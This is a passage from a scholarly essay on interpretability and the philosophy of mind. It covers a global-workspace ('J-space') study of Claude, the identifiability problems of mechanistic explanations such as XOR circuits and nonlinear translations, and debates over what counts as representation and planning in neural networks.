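Direct instructions had less clear effects. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in its J-space. When told to ignore a topic, Claude represented it less often than when told to concentrate on it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it. People have the same trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. But just mentioning a topic sometimes activated it almost as strongly as telling Claude to think about it, so part of the effect may come from reading the word.

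The J-space also has limited capacity. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at once across all layers, and one or two at any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words. Claude could represent two concepts there at the same time, but struggled to do multi-step arithmetic in the J-space while also representing something else.

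### What a workspace adds to selection

An attention head can select information for a single use, while a workspace also makes the selected information available for many uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space does this by replacing "France" with "China" in it and asking for the country's capital, language and continent. All three answers changed to match China. Across similar tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so either the J-space isn't equally important for every subject or the method doesn't capture all of it.

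They also found a small group of attention heads that copy the contents of the J-space from one token to another. Switching off these heads changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But when the researchers inserted a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything, switching off the heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%. The attention operation therefore helps spread information through the workspace, but this doesn't explain how information gets into it. Gurnee and colleagues say their results suggest "some analog of attentional selection", but they haven't identified its mechanism.

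Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, responded at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They regard the finding as a landmark but list several differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, all or nothing, and loops of activity keep it there. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. They also proposed tests for sudden entry, which the first version of the study had not shown.

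Gurnee and colleagues later gave Claude a mixture of two country names in place of one. In the early layers, the activations reflected the mixture's proportions. From about the layer where the workspace begins, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. This looks like competition for a limited space, though Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

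People can also attend to information that doesn't enter their workspace. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* describes experiments in which people attended to objects they weren't conscious of. A model might therefore attend to information that never enters its workspace, depending on which account of attention we accept.

### Networks with a model of their own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, to help control that attention. In 2021 he and Andrew Wilterson tested whether such a model is useful by training a small network to catch a ball by keeping a movable spotlight of attention on it. The network learned the task when it had a representation of where the spotlight was. It performed much worse when this representation was disabled after training, and a network that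 never had the representation learned poorly. The experiment supports the claim that a schema helps to control attention, but the researchers supplied the schema themselves.

Claude may have learned something similar without anyone supplying it. When it thought about citrus fruits or did a sum silently, its J-space contained words such as "thinking" and "focused" as well as the topic. When told not to think about something, it nearly always failed, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials. The version that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant failed just as reliably, but those words appeared in only 17% of its trials.

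Gurnee and colleagues tentatively describe this as a trace of Claude monitoring its own thoughts. They acknowledge that the words may come from the instruction rather than the failure. People who write about trying not to think of something usually say they fail, so a model could associate the instruction with failure without detecting one. To test this, researchers could remove the unwanted topic from the J-space and see whether the failure words disappear too. They would also need to show that the representation controls attention, for instance by strengthening "focused" and checking whether the model holds on to a topic better.

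### Which accounts of attention the results support

The best support for the idea that attention is selection under limited capacity comes from the J-space experiments, where new topics displaced old ones and a second concept disrupted mental arithmetic. The results with overlapping objects give it some behavioural support. Stroop errors are much weaker evidence, because a system with ample capacity could also make them if its training favoured reading the word over naming the colour.

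When Claude is asked about line length, the number enters the J-space and guides the answer, so Wu's account and the workspace theory agree that Claude attends to it. They may disagree about the line break, where the length also guides what Claude does but never enters the J-space. On Wu's account, Claude may still be attending to the length there, but only if it selects the length for that purpose rather than responding to it out of habit. The swap experiment doesn't settle which it does.

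On Mole's account, attending to a task depends on whether any of the resources relevant to it are occupied with something else. Claude can copy a sentence perfectly while representing citrus fruits, which suggests that copying doesn't need the resources used to represent the fruits. Claude could therefore be copying attentively by Mole's standard. Mental arithmetic, however, seems to need those resources, so Claude isn't fully attending to a sum when another concept interferes with it.

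We would expect these mixed results if Hommel and Colzato are right that attention consists of several functions. A model might be good at bringing relevant information into its workspace but bad at ignoring a distracting word. However, the evidence on these two abilities comes mostly from different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Researchers could compare them in one model by giving it a long Stroop list and reading its J-space at each word. If the J-space contains the colour but the model answers with the word, the failure resembles Leela's in the forgotten chess puzzles, where a later step overrides a good answer. If the J-space contains only the word, the model either failed to select the colour or never identified it.

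## What internal evidence cannot settle

Suppose researchers ran that Stroop experiment and found the name of the colour in Claude's J-space just before Claude gave the wrong word. They could not have learned this from a transcript. But a different account of the network might fit the same measurements, or the activations might carry information about the colour without representing it. Even if the activations do represent the colour, researchers would still have to decide whether having it in the J-space counts as attending to it.

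### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation rule out all but one explanation. They call this property identifiability, a term borrowed from statistics. A statistical model's parameters are identifiable if the data could determine their values. The networks they tested were small enough for a computer to try the possible explanations one by one.

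One network learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which means it received two inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to output 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It had two layers of three units each between input and output. There are several ways to compute XOR in steps. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first is true and the second isn't. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas with up to three levels of steps. All 56 give the same outputs for the four possible pairs of inputs, so the network's behaviour can't show which one it uses.

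To find out, they removed parts of the network and checked whether what was left could still compute XOR. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could do so perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a step in a formula. An invented example illustrates why this can have more than one answer. Suppose a unit simply adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | "At least one" (above 0.5) | "Both" (above 1.5) |
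|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Both readings fit the activations, which don't determine where to draw the line. If a second unit also has two readings, there may be four combinations, and the number grows quickly as more units are added. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a formula and looking for groups of units that might hold its intermediate results. They tested each possible match with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas on this network and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

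The larger number is less worrying than it looks, because a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may contribute little to the whole network, and the interpretations came from reading activations, not changing them. Many would probably fail if removing the circuit also had to damage the network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test, which van Duijn and colleagues consider the strongest kind of evidence. Some may describe successive stages of one process, if the first layer computes a result and the second passes it on. But that wouldn't explain why two different formulas both passed.

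Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one more unit.

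Training the network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, so the problem may be less severe in networks with more to do. XOR has only four cases that could expose a wrong explanation, whereas an explanation of how a network plays Sokoban has to fit an enormous number of positions. But nobody has shown that the problem goes away. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

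### When any algorithm fits

To match a network to an algorithm, researchers need a way to translate activations into the algorithm's steps. Single units seldom correspond to single steps, so researchers usually have a program learn the translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be as complicated as we like. They proved that a perfect translation then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, on five assumptions:

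- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because every input produces different activations. A complex enough translation can identify the input from its activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and put in whatever activations produce that answer. The translation is then doing the computation itself, much as a complex probe might have worked out the Othello board instead of reading it from the network.

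The table agent and the search agent in the ten-door maze always take the same routes, so an observer can't tell them apart by their routes. If a network worked like the table agent and met the five assumptions, there would be a translation under which it was searching. Under that translation, swapping part of the "search" from one layout into another would change the network's route just as the search algorithm predicts. Looking inside would then lose its main advantage, which is telling such agents apart.

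The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Language models had to complete sentences like the one GPT-2 Small completed about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. With a complicated translation, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights, at every size they tried, so a perfect match was not evidence that a model used the algorithm.

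However, the translation had low accuracy on names that weren't used to fit it. Friedman and Duede's complaint that current methods are fragile applies well to a result like this, but the failure also suggests a remedy in testing every translation on new cases.

### Simple translations and new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They even grant that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since each translation gives us a way to control the network's output. But they argue that not every such claim explains much. We usually observe only a small sample of what a system does and want to predict what it will do in other cases, or after more training. An explanation helps with this only if the translation reflects how the network itself works. This is a reason to prefer simple translations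 and general algorithms, and to judge them by their predictions.

The main example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees, who see two pairs of objects and have to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. The obvious method is to judge each pair, then compare the judgements. Researchers found this method in a network that had learned the task, although no group of units held either judgement. To find it, they only had to rotate the activations, which means reading the same numbers along different axes, as one might turn a map until a diagonal road runs straight up the page. A complicated translation of the activations could compute the judgements itself, but a rotation is much less able to do so.

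We can also predict from the explanation that a child who uses this method for shapes and faces should be able to use it for arrows, provided she can tell "up" from "down". Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which finding the steps of an algorithm inside language models helped predict whether they would handle altered tasks, such as comparing prices given in Turkish lira.

Simple translations can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a rule that English lacks, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They then searched a small language model for this rule, using translations only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and seemed to find it. When the model processed a sentence about a man, replacing one value in its activations with the value from a sentence about a woman made it favour a plural verb. But the search had joined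 two unrelated directions in the activations, one that distinguished sentences about men from sentences about women and another that pushed verbs towards the plural.

A mistaken finding is easier to believe when the rule is plausible, as in arithmetic. A child adding 27 and 64 carries a one, and a standard set of tests for interpretability methods treats carrying as a plausible step inside language models. A search seemed to find this step in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the "carry" in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such replacements worked well in some layers. But when the researchers erased the two dimensions that the search had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them. Erasing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues call this strong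 evidence rather than proof, because language models can sometimes make up for a missing part.

A successful intervention shows that a change can control the output, but not that the network normally produces the output that way. Ablation helps to test whether it does. The evidence from Sokoban is strong by this standard because Taufeeque and colleagues read the network's routes directly from its channels, without a learned translation, and showed that the network depends on those channels. Their account also helped them extend the network's play to larger levels. It might still be one of several good descriptions, but any other would have to explain the same results.

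### From information to representation

Even a correct account of the mechanism may not tell us what its parts represent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention while we still don't know where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

Something can carry information without representing anything. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that a rock conveys information, just as a thermometer does. A natural reply is that the thermometer, unlike the rock, has the function of representing temperature. Information in this sense is whatever we can learn from a thing's causal history, so unlike a representation, it cannot be false.

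In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who also worked on the paper with Geiger and Icard, proposed three criteria for language-processing systems that reflect this difference: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner list the same three conditions.

The criterion of use requires more than an effect on the output. In the example of the made-up grammar rule, the model's activations carried information about gender, and changing them changed the verb, but the model didn't use that information to choose between "is" and "are". The rhyme sound at Llama's line break is a simpler case, because changing it hardly affected the rhyme.

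Misrepresentation is harder to test. Suppose a unit in a maze network is active whenever door 4 is open. It is also active when door 4 is shut and doors 7 to 10 are all open, which happens in 32 of the 1,024 layouts. In those 32, the network heads for door 4 and gets stuck. We could say that the unit represents door 4 as open and is wrong in 3% of layouts. Or we could say that it represents "either door 4 is open or doors 7 to 10 all are" and is never wrong. Both descriptions fit every activation, and both predict that switching the unit on will send the network towards door 4.

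Geiger and colleagues discuss a problem of this kind and suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler description. Simple descriptions may predict better in general. A system may also tend to correct some of its responses, which is a reason to regard those responses as errors. If the maze network gets a reward for reaching the exit, more training should make the unit stop responding in the 32 layouts, which we could test by running the training.

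But using a system's training to decide what it represents commits us to a view of representation. On Dretske's account, a state represents fruit partly because learning gave it its role. If a network with exactly the same weights as the trained one came about by chance, like the cosmic accident in Block's footnote, Dretske would have to say that it represents nothing, at least until it learned something. Someone who cares only about its present workings would say that it represents the doors just as well as the trained network does. Measuring the two networks couldn't settle this disagreement, because they would have the same activations and respond to every intervention in the same way.

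Philosophers also disagree about which conditions belong on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like Harding's on information and use but rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Harding includes this requirement because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. The paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so we needn't require the possibility of error.

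For plans, it isn't even obvious what would count as an error. Bush and colleagues scored the Sokoban network's arrows by whether the agent later moved that way. If it didn't, the arrow might have been a wrong prediction, or the agent might have changed its plan. Someone who plans to buy milk and then buys juice instead hasn't made a mistake about the future. A plan that couldn't work is a clearer error. When Taufeeque and colleagues altered the signal for a wall, the network planned a route through the wall. That plan is wrong about the level regardless of what the agent does next.

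### From a mechanism to planning

Researchers have to decide what counts as a plan, because activations don't come labelled. Bush and colleagues decided what would count as forming and evaluating a plan before they trained their probes, and Hanna and Ameisen set out two conditions for latent planning. These ideas come largely from watching people and animals that seem to look ahead. More generally, Vilas and colleagues recommend characterising a capacity before trying to explain it.

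Researchers who skip this step can collect facts without understanding much. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke about biologists and a radio. An engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram. A biologist removes a transistor from each of 100 radios and finds that the radios tend to make a peculiar buzzing noise. The biologist may be right that a radio needs the transistor to sound normal, but still have little idea how a radio works.

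In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a classic computer chip as if it were an organism and applied popular methods from neuroscience to it. Neuroscientists often hope that much larger datasets will reveal how the brain processes information, but nobody would know whether an explanation drawn from such data was right. With the chip, Jonas and Kording could perform any experiment they liked and, because people already understand it at every level, compare the results with the right answer. Geiger and colleagues cite them among the many authors who argue that even unlimited access to a brain would leave us far from explaining thought.

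A chip also shows why we need the concept of a search before we can recognise one in internal evidence. The same chip can run the search agent or the table agent. A complete record of its transistors would contain enough information to tell which program was running, but only to someone who knew to look for a growing list of squares reached so far. Someone without the concept of a search would have no reason to single out that list from the millions of other changes on the chip.

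Once researchers have found a mechanism, they have to choose a word for it. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) write that promising work in cognitive science starts with notions such as belief and tries to explain them as information processing. They say AI researchers are now moving in the opposite direction, from information processing to psychology, and ask them to be careful and consistent when comparing artificial and biological intelligence. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* is more critical, arguing that the field has a history of confusing its artefacts with theories of cognition, or even with minds.

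Readers may take a word such as "plan" to mean more than the evidence supports. If they hear that the Sokoban network plans, they may assume that it compares the lengths of its routes, which it doesn't seem to do. They may also picture Qwen-3 working out a whole argument in advance, when the best evidence is that it prepares for the word after "an".

We could describe these systems without using the word "plan". We can say that the Sokoban network builds routes, drops blocked ones and acts on what is left, and that Qwen-3 looks one word ahead. People who disagree about whether these systems plan can agree on all of that. This is a good way to report results, but it doesn't answer the question of whether the systems plan.

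Some ways of grouping mechanisms are more useful than others, and evidence can show which. Suppose that networks which build routes internally also cope with new walls, do better with extra time, and fail when a route is too long for their signals to cover. Calling them all planners would then let us predict a good deal about a new network once we had found routes inside it. If looking one word ahead came with none of these traits, we would have reason to give it a different name. According to Hommel and Colzato, something like this happened with attention.

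This is more convincing as an account of how concepts improve than as a way to settle every case, because a grouping's usefulness depends partly on what we want to predict. An engineer who needs an agent to handle unfamiliar mazes may not care whether it compares several routes or takes the first that works, but a psychologist who wants to compare the agent with a rat may care a lot.

### Compared with the limits of behavioural tests

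Behavioural tests also fail to rule out rival explanations, and Block's machine is an extreme example. Those explanations differ over facts that nobody has observed, such as whether an agent contains a table or a search. An agent that only looks up its routes isn't also searching for them. But when researchers have a network's weights, the rival explanations are usually different descriptions of numbers that everyone can check. Two such descriptions can both be right, for example if the network computes the same result in two places.

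Internal evidence has some of the same limits as behavioural evidence, because researchers usually judge an intervention by its effect on the output. Several theorems show that an agent which behaves well enough in certain ways must have an internal structure that corresponds to its task. However, Geiger and colleagues point out that these theorems don't restrict the translation between the agent and that structure, or specify how the agent represents anything. The theorems therefore leave open most of what a mechanistic study tries to find out.

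More data can greatly narrow the choice between mechanisms. New inputs exposed the translation fitted to particular names, and ablation exposed the false carry. Researchers still have to decide how complicated a translation to allow, but they can test the predictions that follow from that decision. Experiments can also show whether a network carries and uses some information, but not whether representation requires a history of learning or the possibility of error.

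Further measurement is even less useful for deciding what counts as planning. Even a complete record of the agent that searches a maze overnight and looks up a route the next day couldn't settle whether the lookup is planning, because that depends on whether planning has to happen at the time of the choice.
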